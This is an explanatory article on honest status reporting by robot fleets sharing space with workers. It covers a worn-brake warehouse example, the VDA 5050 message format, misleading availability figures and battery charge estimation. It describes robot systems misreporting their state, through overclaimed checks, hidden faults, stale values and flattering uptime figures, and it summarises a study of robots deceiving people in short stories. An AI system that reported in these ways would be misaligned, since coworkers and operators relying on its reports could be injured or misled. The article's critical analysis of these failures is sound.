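# Honest status reporting by robot fleets that work alongside people

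## What a robot's status report is and what makes it honest

Mobile robots carry goods, tow carts and clean floors in warehouses, factories and hospitals, often in the same aisles and corridors as people. A fleet is a group of robots working under common direction, and the fleet control is the central software that gives them orders and receives their reports. A status report is anything a robot or its fleet control conveys about the robot's condition or plans. It can be a data message, a number on a screen, a coloured light, a beep, a spoken sentence, or the way the robot slows before a turn. People act on these reports and usually cannot check them.

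In an invented but ordinary case, a warehouse worker called Dana is moving 200 kilograms of bottled water near the end of a night shift when she finds a transport robot standing at the top of the ramp to the loading dock. Its light is green, and its screen shows a battery at 62 percent, the destination "Dock 4" and the word "Ready". Dana can walk past in front of it, call for help, or load it and let it go down the ramp, and she decides to load it.

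The robot has a worn brake. Suppose nobody has noticed, because the robot slows with its motor in normal driving and needs the friction brake only for emergency stops and for standing on a slope. On level ground, a robot's stopping distance is its speed squared divided by twice its deceleration. From 1.5 metres per second, a good brake that slows the robot by 1.5 metres per second every second stops it in 0.75 metres. A worn brake that slows it by only 0.9 metres per second every second needs 1.25 metres, and more on the ramp with the water on board.

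Choices like Dana's are becoming more common. The International Federation of Robotics, in *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), counted 117,500 transport and logistics robots sold in 2025, 21 percent more than the year before. Amazon announced its millionth robot in July 2025, in a network of more than 300 sites, and Wilkins (2026), in *Amazon Has Now Deployed Over 1 Million Robots*, puts the company's workforce at over 1.5 million people. But as btw.media's *Amazon robotics at one million machines* points out, most of these robots move shelves or packages inside structured facilities, so the total is a poor guide to how many of them share a floor with people.

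Brad Greenwood, a business professor whom Wilkins quotes, observes that for a century most automation happened away from workers, whereas the new robots are physically close to them and can dictate the pace of work. Dana needs to know about a robot's brakes and has a couple of seconds to find out, while a person separated from the machine by a fence has little need to know.

### Who receives the reports

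Dana is a coworker, someone who works in the same space as the robots, whether or not she operates them. A hospital visitor who meets a robot in a corridor is a bystander, with the same needs as a coworker but less training. The operator watches the fleet control's screen, assigns jobs, and stops or restarts robots. The maintenance technician repairs the robots, and the site manager decides how many to run, where, and with how many people around them. On a small site, one person may hold two of these roles.

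| Recipient | Battery | Faults | Intent (what the robot is about to do) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coworker or bystander | Whether the robot might stop dead beside them or with their load | Whether they can safely pass it, load it or touch it | Where it will move in the next few seconds |
| Operator | Whether it can finish the job and still reach a charger | Whether to halt it and who takes over its work | Its route and its next jobs |
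| Maintenance technician | How far the battery has aged | Which part, what reading, taken when, and how often before | Whether it could start moving during the repair |
| Site manager | How many robots will be available per shift | Repeated faults and overdue repairs | Where the robots' routes cross people's |

Sending everything to everybody would not meet these needs. In *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025) warn that overly transparent systems can overwhelm their users, and recommend simple explanations for everyday users and detailed ones for developers. That is sensible, but a designer who turns a brake measurement into a coloured light also decides what Dana won't see.

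An honest report must match what the system's own evidence supports and include everything the recipient needs to act safely. "The system" here includes the fleet control. If a failed brake test is in the central log while the robot's screen shows "Ready", the report on the screen is not honest, even if the robot's onboard computer never received the test result. The second condition makes honesty depend on who is reading. "Brake pad 2 mm" is a complete report for a technician, but Dana can do nothing with it because she needs to be told "Do not load".

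### Trust, reliance and the worth of a green light

Trustworthiness is a property of the robot, and Mazzola and colleagues include in it the robot's abilities, reliability, safety, appearance and social behaviour. A person's trust in the robot also depends on the person and the situation, so neither trust nor trustworthiness can serve as a measure of the other. Trusting a robot more than it deserves is called overtrust, and trusting it less than it deserves is called undertrust. Calibrated trust rises and falls with what the robot can actually do. Mazzola and colleagues call their version of this goal "justified trust" and add that the robot must communicate enough for people to understand its behaviour. Their position paper offers a vocabulary and a proposal but no experiment, so it does not show that more communication produces better trust.

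Reliance is what people do because they trust a robot, such as leaving it unwatched. Trust and reliance are easy to confuse because an onlooker sees only the behaviour. Dana may load the robot while doubting it, because people at the dock are waiting and the robots set the pace. Or she may trust it completely and still put a chock under the wheel because the site rules require one. So it helps for experimenters who study trust in robots to ask people what they think as well as watch what they do.

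How far people can trust a green light depends on what the light is connected to. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 robots in a fleet have worn brakes. If the light depends only on the battery and the motor, a green robot has a 2 percent chance of a worn brake, the same as any other robot. Suppose the light is then also connected to a brake test that catches nine in ten worn brakes and never fails a good one. Eighteen of the robots with worn brakes turn amber, and the other two are among the 982 that stay green. The green light looks the same to people in the aisle, but a green robot's chance of having a worn brake has fallen to about 0.2 percent.

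Mazzola and colleagues note that first-hand experience can correct expectations. This is plausible for batteries, because people can see when a robot dies with 20 percent on its screen. They learn much less about an emergency brake this way. It may go unused for months, and during that time Dana has only the report to go on in deciding how much to trust the brake.

### Four ways to get "Ready" onto the screen

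The simplest failure is an honest measurement error. Suppose dust shifts a sensor's reading, so it estimates a brake pad's thickness at 4 millimetres when a technician's gauge would show 2. The site replaces pads at 3 millimetres, so the fleet control system treats this one as good. The report is false, but it matches the evidence the system had, and the remedy is a better sensor or a check by hand. But if the manufacturer knows the sensor can be wrong by 2 millimetres, and the technician's screen shows "4.0 mm" with no margin of error, the report implies more certainty than the evidence supports.

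A stale value was correct when it was measured but may no longer be. The sensor measured 4 millimetres some weeks ago, then its cable came loose, and the fleet control still displays the last number it received. If the date of the reading appears beside the number, the report is honest, though not very useful, but without the date any reader will take the number for a current reading.

An omission leaves a known fault or gap unreported without stating anything false. In this version of the example, the sensor works, the reading is 2 millimetres, and fleet control has booked a repair for next Tuesday. To make this purely an omission, the robot's screen no longer shows the word "Ready", only the battery level and the destination, both of which are correct. Dana still learns nothing about the brake and loads the water.

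Overclaiming means reporting better health, more certainty or more finished work than the system's own evidence supports. Suppose the screen reads "Brakes checked: OK". The check sent a current through the coil that releases the brake and found the circuit intact, but it never measured how hard the brake grips. An engineer who knows the test might defend each word of the message, but Dana takes it as an assurance that the robot can stop, which nobody has tested.

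All four look much alike to her. An investigator can tell them apart afterwards only with a record of what the sensor measured and when, what the fleet control did with the reading, and what the screen displayed. Telling them apart matters because their remedies have almost nothing in common. For example, a more accurate sensor won't correct an omission, and a new rule about wording won't fix a disconnected cable.

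### Dishonest reports without a dishonest robot

A robot's status report can be dishonest even though the robot has no wish to mislead anyone, because people decide what its software displays. Someone chose 3 millimetres as the point at which a warning appears. If they had chosen 2, more robots would stay at work and fewer coworkers would see a warning, and a manager who is short of robots has a reason to prefer that. Someone also decided what the light does when the brake sensor sends no data. If the light stays green by default, it indicates that the brakes are fine when there is no evidence that they are.

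Wording leaves the most room for a correct report to mislead. A manual may define "Ready" as "charged and without a current job", so the screen is correct by that definition but misleads Dana, who reads it as "safe to load". Figures can mislead in a similar way. In one trial of Amazon's Vulcan Pick, a robotic system that takes items from storage, btw.media reports that 90.9 percent of extraction attempts succeeded. Yet the system completed 4,690 of the 6,561 requests it received, or about 71.5 percent. This figure is lower because it also counts requests deferred in planning and other failures. Both percentages are correct, but a site manager who saw only the higher one would put too few people on the shift.

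A careless default is not a lie, so whether a report was honest is a separate question from whether anybody deserves blame for it. An auditor who judges a report against the system's evidence can compare the log with the screen, without guessing what an engineer had in mind. Some innocent software bugs will then count as dishonest reports, but this seems acceptable because the load on the ramp is equally dangerous whether or not anyone meant to mislead.

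### Three kinds of robot deception

The philosopher John Danaher also leaves intention out of the definition. *Criticizing Danaher’s Approach to Superficial State Deception* quotes his definition, under which deception arises whenever "signals or representations are used to create a false or misleading impression". Read broadly, this covers even the dusty brake sensor, which would not count as dishonest under the test of an honest report. Danaher then sorts robot deception by what the false impression is about.

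External state deception misrepresents the world outside the robot. Sætra (2020), in *The Parasitic Nature of Social AI*, gives the example of a robot that announces an earthquake in Australia when there was none. Hidden state deception conceals a capacity or internal state that the robot has, while superficial state deception suggests one that it lacks. Sætra argues that people can respond socially to a robot while fully aware that it is a machine, so this awareness may do little to protect them against such signals.

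In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary people draw the same distinctions. They recruited 507 people online and kept 498 after screening. Each participant read one of three short stories. In the external story, a robot caring for an elderly woman tells her that her dead husband is still alive. In the hidden story, a housekeeping robot in a rented holiday home records the guests without their knowledge. In the superficial story, a robot in a home goods store expresses pain while moving a heavy object with an employee. Participants then rated their approval from −100 to +100 and the robot's deceptiveness from 0 to 100.

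| Story | Mean approval | Mean deceptiveness |
|---|---|---|
| External: the lie to Maria | +22.7 | 62.4 |
| Superficial: the expression of pain | −39.3 | 60.4 |
| Hidden: the secret recording | −74.6 | 78.3 |

People found the robot's lie to Maria about as deceptive as its pretense of pain, but they approved of the lie and disapproved of the pretense. The story a person had read accounted for 35 percent of the variation in approval but only 6 percent in perceived deceptiveness. So people's approval did not depend only on how deceptive they found the robot's behavior. Many justified the lie as a way to spare Maria's feelings or keep her from harm. For the secret recording, 38 people offered one of the common justifications, and 58 wrote that nothing could justify it.

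In the recording story, about 80 percent of readers named a deceiver besides the robot, according to the study's results (its discussion gives 85 percent), and 111 of the 161 readers named the owner or manager of the property. In each of the other two stories, at least three-quarters named nobody else. The recording result is relevant to fleets because the employer who runs the robots is easy to identify. People can also blame an agent less when they think it is automated. Rosero and colleagues cite research by Gratch and Fast in which students blamed a pre-programmed agent for harsh feedback less than they blamed an avatar they took for a live human.

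These findings may not transfer directly to a warehouse. Participants read a text and moved sliders, with no robot present and no consequences for their decisions. On average, they took just under five minutes and rated their own experience with robots at 24.5 out of 100. A more serious problem is that each kind of deception appeared in only one story, and the stories differed in many other ways. The −74.6 for secretly filming guests in their lodgings may measure anger about the invasion of privacy rather than disapproval of the hidden state. A hidden brake fault could injure someone without invading anyone's privacy, and the study cannot show how people would rate that. In each group, between 28 and 40 percent of participants also failed to name the intended behaviour explicitly when asked what they had been judging.

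The story about Anita comes closest to showing a fleet at work. Anita responds to the robot's pain by telling it to stop and having another employee take its place. The robot has in effect reported a fault it does not have, and a person does the lifting instead. A false alarm that the evidence does not support is also a dishonest report, and it leaves coworkers with extra work.

Fault reports can fall under any of Danaher's headings. Failing to report a known worn brake hides a state. "Brakes checked: OK", sent after a test that never measured the grip, signals a state without evidence for it, and if the fleet control also holds a reading of 2 millimetres, the message hides a state too. "Aisle clear" and "Delivered to Dock 4" are reports about the outside world, and when they are false, they lack the excuse that participants found for the lie to Maria. Signalling a turn that the robot has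 not planned falls under the same heading as the false pain, because a plan is an internal state.

Battery reports mostly describe the robot's internal state. A screen that shows 62 percent when the system's own data support 45 displays energy the robot lacks. If fleet control has data showing that a battery has aged badly, leaving this out is concealment, even if every number on the screen is correct. A hidden reserve is harder to judge. The designer lets the display reach zero while the battery still holds enough charge for a few more metres. This conceals a capacity the robot has, but it errs on the safe side for anyone who might otherwise load the robot and send it off. It may still matter a good deal to the operator. If a robot stalls at a fire exit, an operator who doesn't know about the reserve will look for people to push it when they could have driven it away themselves.

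## The message a robot sends to its fleet control

Dana can read a robot's screen from a metre away, but an operator in an office has only what the robot has sent to the fleet control over the wireless network. A fleet with robots from several manufacturers needs a common format for these messages, such as VDA 5050. Two German industry associations publish it, the VDA for the car industry and the VDMA for machine builders. Fraunhofer IML's *Interoperability of systems* describes it as the de facto standard.

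The current text, VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), is version 3.0.0. Its use is voluntary, and it states that it is not a safety standard. KIT, the Karlsruhe university whose logistics institute leads the development, points out that the robots must also meet local safety standards. Following the format exactly does not make a message an honest report.

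According to idealworks (2026), a vendor of mobile robots, version 3.0 removed ambiguities that had caused inconsistent implementation of earlier versions in the field. Under those versions, identical messages from two makes of robot may therefore not always have meant the same thing.

### When the robot reports

A robot sends its messages to a broker, a server that passes each one on to every program subscribed to it. The state message matters most here. It contains the robot's whole condition, including its progress, battery and errors, so the fleet control never has to combine a new error list with an old position.

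The robot must send a state message whenever one of a list of events occurs, and otherwise at least every 30 seconds. The list includes a new order, a waypoint passed, a start or stop, a change of load, an emergency stop, a change of operating mode, any change in the errors, and the start or end of charging, but not a change in the charge level.

This omission is harmless in ordinary driving, because a battery that loses 10 percentage points an hour loses less than a tenth of a point in 30 seconds. The omission matters only when the battery estimate jumps. For instance, if the battery's software detects a weak cell and corrects the estimate from 40 percent to 12, the fleet control may go on planning with 40 percent for up to half a minute. A manufacturer can avoid this delay by having the robot raise a low-battery error, which triggers a message at once.

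A robot's reported position goes out of date quickly. At 1.5 metres per second, a robot covers 45 metres in 30 seconds, so on a long stretch without waypoints its last state message may place it in the wrong aisle. VDA 5050 has an optional second channel for frequent position updates. In *Teleoperating Mobile Robots via VDA 5050*, Wagner, Toenning and colleagues set this channel to ten messages a second in their simulated fleet traffic.

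State messages are sent on a "best effort" basis, which means that nobody confirms their arrival. Each message repeats every active error, so if one is lost, the next still reports those errors after a delay. But if a person steps into the robot's protective field, the zone its safety scanner monitors, and steps out two seconds later, the message about the entry may be lost, and the fleet control then never receives a report of it. The only trace is a gap in the message numbers, which goes unnoticed unless somebody checks for gaps.

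Changi General Hospital's *RoMi-H CHART Framework*, a set of requirements for robot suppliers in Singapore, has the sender keep every message until the receiver confirms it. If no confirmation arrives, the sender repeats the message until a set cut-off time, after which the system sends out an alert. Repeating messages uses network capacity, and a message that arrives after many attempts may be out of date, but a late fault report is still better than none.

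### One message, field by field

The robot at the top of Dana's ramp might send the following message, which is invented and omits several fields to save space.

```
{
  "headerId": 48211,
  "timestamp": "2026-11-18T03:40:12.250Z",
  "serialNumber": "T-117",
  "orderId": "water-0932",
  "lastNodeId": "ramp-top",
  "nodeStates": [{"nodeId": "dock-4", "sequenceId": 2, "released": true}],
  "actionStates": [{"actionId": "wait-for-load", "actionStatus": "RUNNING"}],
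  "driving": false,
  "operatingMode": "AUTOMATIC",
  "mobileRobotPosition": {"x": 41.2, "y": 7.9, "theta": 1.57,
      "mapId": "floor-0", "localized": true, "localizationScore": 0.58},
  "powerSupply": {"stateOfCharge": 62.0, "batteryHealth": 81,
      "charging": false, "range": 5200},
  "errors": [],
  "safetyState": {"activeEmergencyStop": "NONE", "fieldViolation": false}
}
```

The "headerId" is the running number that makes gaps visible, and the timestamp gives the time of the message. Robot T-117 is working on order "water-0932". It last passed the top of the ramp and has one waypoint left, Dock 4. "Released" means the fleet control has cleared the route to Dock 4. The robot is under automatic control and is standing still while it waits for a load.

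The position is in metres on the map of the ground floor. "Localized: true" means that the fleet control can trust the position, and the score of 0.58 is the quality of the fix on a scale from 0 to 1. The battery is 62 percent charged, its health is 81 percent, and it is not charging. The robot estimates that it can drive another 5,200 metres. There are no active errors, nobody has pressed an emergency stop, and nothing is inside the protective field.

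The word "Ready" that Dana sees on the screen isn't in the message. Somebody has written a rule that produces it, perhaps from the automatic mode and the empty error list. Nothing in the message describes the brake either. "activeEmergencyStop: NONE" means only that no emergency stop is in force, so it doesn't show whether one would work. The closest figure is the maximum deceleration with a full load, which is in the factsheet, a separate message that describes the type of robot. That figure would stay the same however worn this particular robot's brake was.

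The timestamp can also mislead, because it applies to the whole message and the battery and position values have no times of their own. If the battery sensor's cable came loose on Monday, the robot can keep sending Monday's reading of 62 percent all week, with a new timestamp every 30 seconds. A fleet control that checks only the age of messages will treat the old reading as current.

### What an error level tells the operator

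VDA grades errors by what the robot can still do.

| Error level | Attention needed | Current order | New orders | Example in the specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WARNING | None at once | Continues | Accepts | A dirty laser scanner |
| URGENT | Immediate | Continues | Accepts | A low battery |
| CRITICAL | Immediate | Cannot continue | Accepts | Picking up an object that is not there |
| FATAL | A person must intervene | Cannot continue | Refuses | The robot has lost its position |

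This scale is sensible for planning work because the fleet control can use it to decide whether to reassign a job, but it is a poor guide to danger. A robot with a worn brake can still finish its order and take another, so its fault is a WARNING or at most URGENT under the definitions, and the robot keeps working at either level. It will stop only if the manufacturer has programmed it to refuse work when the brake wears thin. The section on fault detection discusses when a robot should report a fault at all.

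The specification predefines 22 error types, which concern orders, maps, zones, routes, memory and position. Only one of them, loss of position, is FATAL. None concerns a brake, a motor or a battery cell. Manufacturers may add their own types, so robots from two manufacturers can report the same fault, such as a worn brake, under different names and at different levels. An operator of a mixed fleet has to know both versions.

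The levels do not always match their definitions, either. A robot that receives an order while it is in service mode, for example, must answer with the error "MOBILE_ROBOT_NOT_AVAILABLE" at the level WARNING, even though WARNING is supposed to mean that the robot can take new orders. A fleet control that read the level and ignored the type would treat the robot as available when it is not.

Some errors also disappear before anyone has dealt with their cause. If a robot cannot reach a waypoint, it reports the error only until it accepts a new order. An operator who checks the screen after that won't see the error, even if a pallet is still blocking the way.

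With version 3.0, robots' error messages can now appear in the local languages stored on the vehicle (VDA, 2026). A robot can also add a hint on how to solve the problem. Dana would benefit if someone put these texts on the robot's own screen, but the specification covers only the link to the fleet control.

### Who is driving

An error list means little without the robot's operating mode, which is one of seven. In AUTOMATIC, the fleet control has full control. In SEMIAUTOMATIC, it still has control and the robot steers itself, but a person sets the speed. In INTERVENED, a person has taken over temporarily and the robot has kept its order. In MANUAL, a person drives, and the robot deletes its order on entering the mode. SERVICE lets authorised staff change settings, and TEACH_IN is for teaching the robot something, such as a new map.

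The seventh, STARTUP, carries the main risk of false reassurance because a robot's state message may be incomplete or invalid while the robot is starting up. An empty error list at that point is no evidence that the robot is healthy. A fleet control that turns the light green on the first message after a restart reports the robot as healthy without evidence.

The difference between INTERVENED and MANUAL matters to anyone standing near the robot. Suppose Dana uses the hand control to steer a robot around a spilled box. If the robot was in MANUAL, it has no order to continue afterward, but if it was in INTERVENED and goes straight back to AUTOMATIC, it continues its old order and may drive off while she is still beside it.

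Wagner and colleagues observe that VDA 5050 does not natively represent teleoperation, in which a distant person steers the robot by video. Companies usually add it separately for each type of robot. Wagner and colleagues propose an extension with its own status messages. Without such an extension, the standard message does not reliably show the fleet control who is steering.

### When the messages stop

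Silence for 30 seconds may be normal, so the fleet control needs another way to notice a broken connection. When a robot connects, it leaves a message called its last will with the broker, and the robot and broker then exchange a regular heartbeat signal. If the heartbeat fails, the broker publishes the last will, which contains "CONNECTION_BROKEN". VDA 5050 requires the broker to deliver this message at least once, a stricter standard than best effort.

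The robot wrote this notice when it connected, so the notice's timestamp is always out of date. If an operator's screen copied that timestamp, it would show a robot losing contact at the start of the shift when it actually lost contact a minute ago. The fleet control therefore has to use its own clock to record the loss. The specification also rightly warns against using the connection notice to check a robot's health, since a robot can be faulty while perfectly connected or lose reception while working normally.

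A robot that loses contact continues its order up to the last waypoint that the fleet control has released. In Dana's case that is Dock 4, at the bottom of the ramp. If the connection breaks while she is loading the water, and a technician finds the failed brake test in the log a minute later, the operator can cancel the order, but the cancellation won't reach the robot and it will go down the ramp.

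Meanwhile, the operator's screen may still list T-117 at the top, with 62 percent and no errors. An honest display would grey out these values, show how old they are and mark the stretch of route where the robot might be. The notice provides the information needed for this, but VDA 5050 does not cover what the operator's screen should show.

A robot can also stop reporting by design. Version 3.0 adds a power-saving state called HIBERNATING, in which the robot stays connected but stops sending state messages. The fleet control must then treat the last message as a record of the robot's past state.

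### Telling "none" from "unknown"

The format lets the fleet control distinguish a robot that is carrying nothing from one that can't tell whether it is carrying something. A robot that can tell sends an empty list of loads when it is carrying nothing, while a robot that has no means of telling must leave the field out. The message from T-117 has no "loads" field, so nobody should conclude that the robot is empty.

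An empty error list means that the robot "has no active errors", but a robot without a brake sensor sends the same empty list as one whose sensor has just found the brake in good order. The state message doesn't list which faults the robot can detect, so a site manager has to ask the manufacturer about each part. Adding a list of monitored parts to the factsheet would easily fix this.

The same confusion appears in manufacturers' own formats. *7.7 System Status*, a documentation page from the Chinese robot maker AGIBOT, gives a sample report for a robot with two battery slots. One slot has no battery plugged in and shows zero volts, but its field for abnormal states still reads "NORMAL". A program that counted "NORMAL" entries would wrongly find two good batteries.

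An error list that has reached its maximum length can also be incomplete. The list must include all active errors, but a manufacturer can set a maximum number of errors per message in the factsheet. The description of that limit does not include a rule for which errors a robot should drop when it has too many.

The charging flag has a different flaw, since it mixes a physical fact with a judgement about availability. A robot sends "true" when it is charging, but may send "false" only when it is not charging and can take orders. A robot that has stopped in an aisle with a FATAL error therefore has no valid value to send, because it isn't charging and can't take orders. The *power_msgs/BatteryState.msg* format in ROS, a widely used open-source software kit for robots, avoids part of this problem by having separate fields for "charging" and "connected to the charger but not necessarily charging".

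The robot's uncertainty about its position has almost no effect on the fleet control's decisions. The localization score is for logging and display only. The fleet control relies instead on the field "localized", which the robot may set to "false" only when it can no longer determine its position at all. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 therefore have the same effect on the robot's orders. This rule is defensible because manufacturers can compute the score in different ways, so a 0.6 from one may be worth a 0.8 from another. But the same restriction applies to a second field, which gives the possible error in metres. The defence is weaker for this field because a metre is the same length for every manufacturer.

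Robots can also send free-form "information" entries, which are only for display and debugging, so the fleet control software must not act on them. If a manufacturer puts "brake pad 2 mm" there and no operator reads it, the effect is the same as if the robot had not sent it.

The specification sets no accuracy requirement for charge, health or range. Charge and health are percentages from 0 to 100, and range is in metres. The specification describes range as the distance the robot can drive on its current charge, but does not specify the load or slope. A robot with permanent mains power must report a charge of 100, so the charge value does not always describe a battery.

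Yet the fleet control acts on these figures. The factsheet sets a critical charge level, at or below which the fleet control should send the robot only to a charger. Suppose this level is 20 percent and the robot's estimate is 17 points too high. If the error stays constant, the robot's actual charge will be down to 3 percent before the rule applies. The section on batteries covers how robots estimate their charge and how far off those estimates can be.

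### What other formats do with missing values

ROS messages mostly pass between programs inside a robot, before anything reaches the fleet control. ROS's *BatteryState* message requires only one measured value, the voltage. The sender enters NaN ("not a number") for any unmeasured temperature, current, charge or percentage. The battery health field uses code zero for "unknown", so a program that never fills in the field reports "unknown" by default. ROS's separate diagnostics message grades each component as OK, WARN, ERROR or STALE, and STALE would suit the sensor with the loose cable.

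VDA 5050 does not allow NaN, so someone who connects a ROS robot to a VDA 5050 fleet must decide what to send when the battery percentage is missing. Sending zero would make the robot go to the charger for no reason, and sending the last known value would hide the fact that the current one is missing. Raising an error is the honest choice, but it takes more work.

Software can fill in a well-designed message incorrectly. In October 2024, PVijayaGanesh started the forum thread *Battery percentage reported by the robot is outside of the valid range* to ask for help with a small TurtleBot3 robot and Open-RMF, an open-source fleet control. The robot's software had filled the ROS message with zeros for temperature, current, charge and capacity, where the definition specifies NaN. It also gave the percentage as 76.11, although the ROS field runs from 0 to 1.

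The fleet control received a charge reading of 3,221.99 percent. A program can produce this number by mistaking 32.22 percent for a fraction and multiplying it by 100. Open-RMF rejected the value, logged an error about twice a second and kept its previous charge figure. It was right to reject the value, but any screen that showed the old figure without a warning would have presented it as current.

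A range check catches only impossible numbers. If a robot with 0.9 percent of its charge left reports 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 100, a program that reads the number as a fraction would show 90 percent. The check would miss this error because 90 percent is a possible charge.

The American MassRobotics standard does less than VDA 5050. Robotics 24/7's *MassRobotics Publishes Interoperability Standard for Autonomous Mobile Robots* describes two messages, one for setup and one for status, and neither gives a robot orders. MassRobotics explains that robots of different makes use them to share their location, speed, direction, health and availability. People can send similar information about themselves from a mobile device, so a coworker can appear in the same stream as the robots. Choi of BlueBotics notes that compliance is voluntary.

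What fleet control receives also depends on the software that prepares the report. InOrbit's *massrobotics_amr_sender* translates ROS messages into MassRobotics reports. Its first full release, in June 2021, could pass on battery data but not error codes, and the program didn't support those until October 2022. For those sixteen months, a receiver could not tell from the absence of error codes whether a robot using this program had faults.

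### How true messages add up to a flattering figure

Site managers rarely read individual messages. They get a summary, most commonly availability, the share of time in which the robots could work. For example, 40 robots on an eight-hour shift have 320 robot-hours. If the fleet control adds up the time robots spent with a CRITICAL or FATAL error and gets 12 hours, availability is 308 of 320 hours, or 96.3 percent.

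During the same shift, robots also stood blocked for 10 hours without reporting an error. A robot must report an error when it determines that it cannot reach a waypoint, but it may first wait for someone to move a pallet out of its way, and its manufacturer chooses how long it waits. People drove robots by hand for another 8 hours. Robots were also out of contact for 5 hours, while the fleet control kept counting them as available based on their last state, "AUTOMATIC" with no errors.

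| Counted as unavailable | Hours lost | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Declared faults | 12 | 96.3% |
| Also blocked without an error | 22 | 93.1% |
| Also driven by hand | 30 | 90.6% |
| Also out of contact | 35 | 89.1% |

Every message behind the 96.3 percent figure may be true. The figure is misleading only when someone presents it as the share of time the fleet could do its work. Counting the hours when robots were blocked or driven by hand raises the lost time from 18 to 45 minutes per robot per shift, and a manager planning staff for the shift needs the larger number.

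A vendor can object that people left the pallet in the aisle, and that staff may have driven the robots by hand for their own convenience. The report should therefore keep the causes separate, and 96.3 percent is a fair answer to how often the robots broke down. But the report should still include the other hours.

The choice of availability figure can change what a customer pays. VDMA's *Mobile Robots* notes that "robot-as-a-service", in which customers rent robots instead of buying them, is becoming more common. A hypothetical contract for the 40 robots might charge 1,000 euros each per month, with 2 percent off the bill for every full point of availability below 95. At 96.3 percent, the customer pays 40,000 euros. At 90.6 percent, the discount is 8 percent and the vendor loses 3,200 euros a month. If the vendor's software also computes the availability, the vendor is assessing its own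 performance.

Customers can also have reasons to distort the figures. A customer who wants the discount can leave robots in manual mode longer than necessary, and a manager who argued for buying the fleet may prefer to show the board the flattering figure. Payment per completed task creates a different incentive, to overstate how much the robots finish. When an action fails and a person resolves it, VDA 5050 lets the action's status change from "RETRIABLE" to "FINISHED", so a report that counts only finished actions counts the person's work as the robot's.

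Sites can protect themselves by keeping their own copy of the state messages, which any subscriber to the broker can record. They can use the mode, movement and remaining waypoints to find many of the hours in which a robot had work but did none, whatever error level the manufacturer chose. Changi General Hospital's requirements include a log of at least two weeks, but two weeks would be too short for checking a monthly bill.

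The consultant Neely (2026), in *Automation exception logs (robotics)*, advises buyers to ask vendors how often a robot stops, what it does then and who notices. In Neely's example, Xiaomi ran a trial of two humanoid robots over an eight-hour factory shift and reported no malfunctions, but declined to say how many parts they had sorted. The robots could have been available 100 percent of the time and still done very little work.

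Payment by uptime can also affect the messages themselves, because manufacturers choose the levels of their own error types. Suppose 4 of the 12 fault hours came from worn brakes, which the manufacturer had graded CRITICAL. If a software update regrades worn brakes as URGENT, availability rises to 97.5 percent. Part of that gain is real, because a robot must stop for a CRITICAL error but may keep driving on worn brakes if the error is only URGENT.

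## Battery charge, battery health and remaining range

The 62 percent on the screen of Dana's robot is an estimate of the battery's state of charge, which is the energy left as a percentage of what the battery can hold now. That capacity shrinks as the battery ages. The robot can't measure the remaining energy directly because it is stored in the chemistry of the electrodes, so software estimates the state of charge from sensor readings of current, voltage and temperature.

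Engineers usually measure a battery's charge in ampere-hours (Ah). A battery that delivers 2 amperes for 3 hours has discharged 6 Ah.

### Counting the current

The simplest method starts from a known level, usually a full battery, and keeps a running account of the current that flows out and in:

$$\mathrm{SOC}_{k+1} = \mathrm{SOC}_k - \frac{\eta \, i_k \, \Delta t}{Q}$$

SOC is the state of charge as a fraction, *i* is the current in amperes (positive when the battery discharges), Δ*t* is the time since the last reading in hours, and *Q* is the capacity in ampere-hours. The efficiency η accounts for charge that enters the battery but is never recovered. *A virtual sensor fusion approach for state of charge estimation* (2025) sets η to 1 during discharge and to a value between 0 and 1 during charging.

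Both the capacity *Q* and the measured current *i* can be wrong. A battery pack rated at 40 Ah that has aged to 32 Ah has a state of health of 80 percent. If it starts full and the robot draws 24 Ah over 10 hours, 8 of the 32 Ah remain, or 25 percent. A meter that still assumes a capacity of 40 Ah shows 40 percent. If the current sensor also reads 0.2 amperes too low for those 10 hours, the meter misses 2 Ah of the draw and shows 45 percent.

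| | Ah counted as drawn | Capacity used | Charge shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct figures | 24 | 32 | 25% |
| Old capacity | 24 | 40 | 40% |
| Old capacity and a low current reading | 22 | 40 | 45% |

The pack is empty after 32 Ah. If the capacity figure is the only error, the meter shows 20 percent at that moment. A fleet control system that sends robots to the charger at 20 percent would therefore send this one just as its battery runs out. If the sensor is wrong too, the battery runs out when the meter shows about 27 percent, before the system would send the robot to charge.

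The bad current sensor causes an honest measurement error, because nothing in the meter's data reveals the fault. The lost capacity, however, may well be on record, since a robot's state message has a field for battery health. A system that has a health figure of 80 percent and still divides by 40 is overclaiming, even if the cause is only a constant that nobody updated.

Errors in the count also accumulate. Over 24 hours, the same sensor misses 4.8 Ah, or 12 percentage points on this meter. A full charge resets the count, but many fleets charge their robots for a few minutes between jobs, and those robots may not reach 100 percent for days.

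### Looking up the voltage

A second method needs no record of past use. A resting battery's voltage falls as the battery empties, so the software can measure the voltage and look up the matching charge in a table. The battery must be resting because current flowing through its internal resistance lowers the voltage. For example, a current of 10 amperes through a thousandth of an ohm lowers it by 10 millivolts.

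That matters because the voltage of lithium iron phosphate (LFP) cells barely falls through the middle of the charge range. *Residual Bias Compensation Dual Extended Kalman Filter for Physics-Based SOC Estimation* (Guo, Couto and colleagues, 2025) describes these cells as favoured for their safety, stability and cost. Stockhammer, Rettenwander and Huber (2026) report measurements of the plateau in *Electric Racing Kart with BLDC Drive, LiFePO4 Battery System, Traction Control*, which covers a kart they built as a school diploma project in Austria in 2015–16. While charging its 24 cells for the first time, they found that the voltage changed by only 0.7 to 1.8 millivolts per percentage point of charge. At that slope, a 10-millivolt error shifts the charge estimate by between 6 and 14 points.

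A nearly empty or nearly full LFP cell is easy to recognise because the voltage curve bends at both ends. But a working robot spends most of its shift between those ends, where even a large error in the charge estimate corresponds to almost no difference in voltage.

### Combining the two with a Kalman filter

Current counting is smooth but drifts, and voltage lookup does not drift but is coarse. A Kalman filter combines them in a loop. It first predicts the charge by counting the current since the last step. A model of the battery then calculates the voltage that should go with that charge. The filter compares this with the measured voltage and moves the charge estimate part of the way towards agreement. How far it moves depends on the gain:

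$$\text{gain} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{count}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{count}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{voltage}}^2}$$

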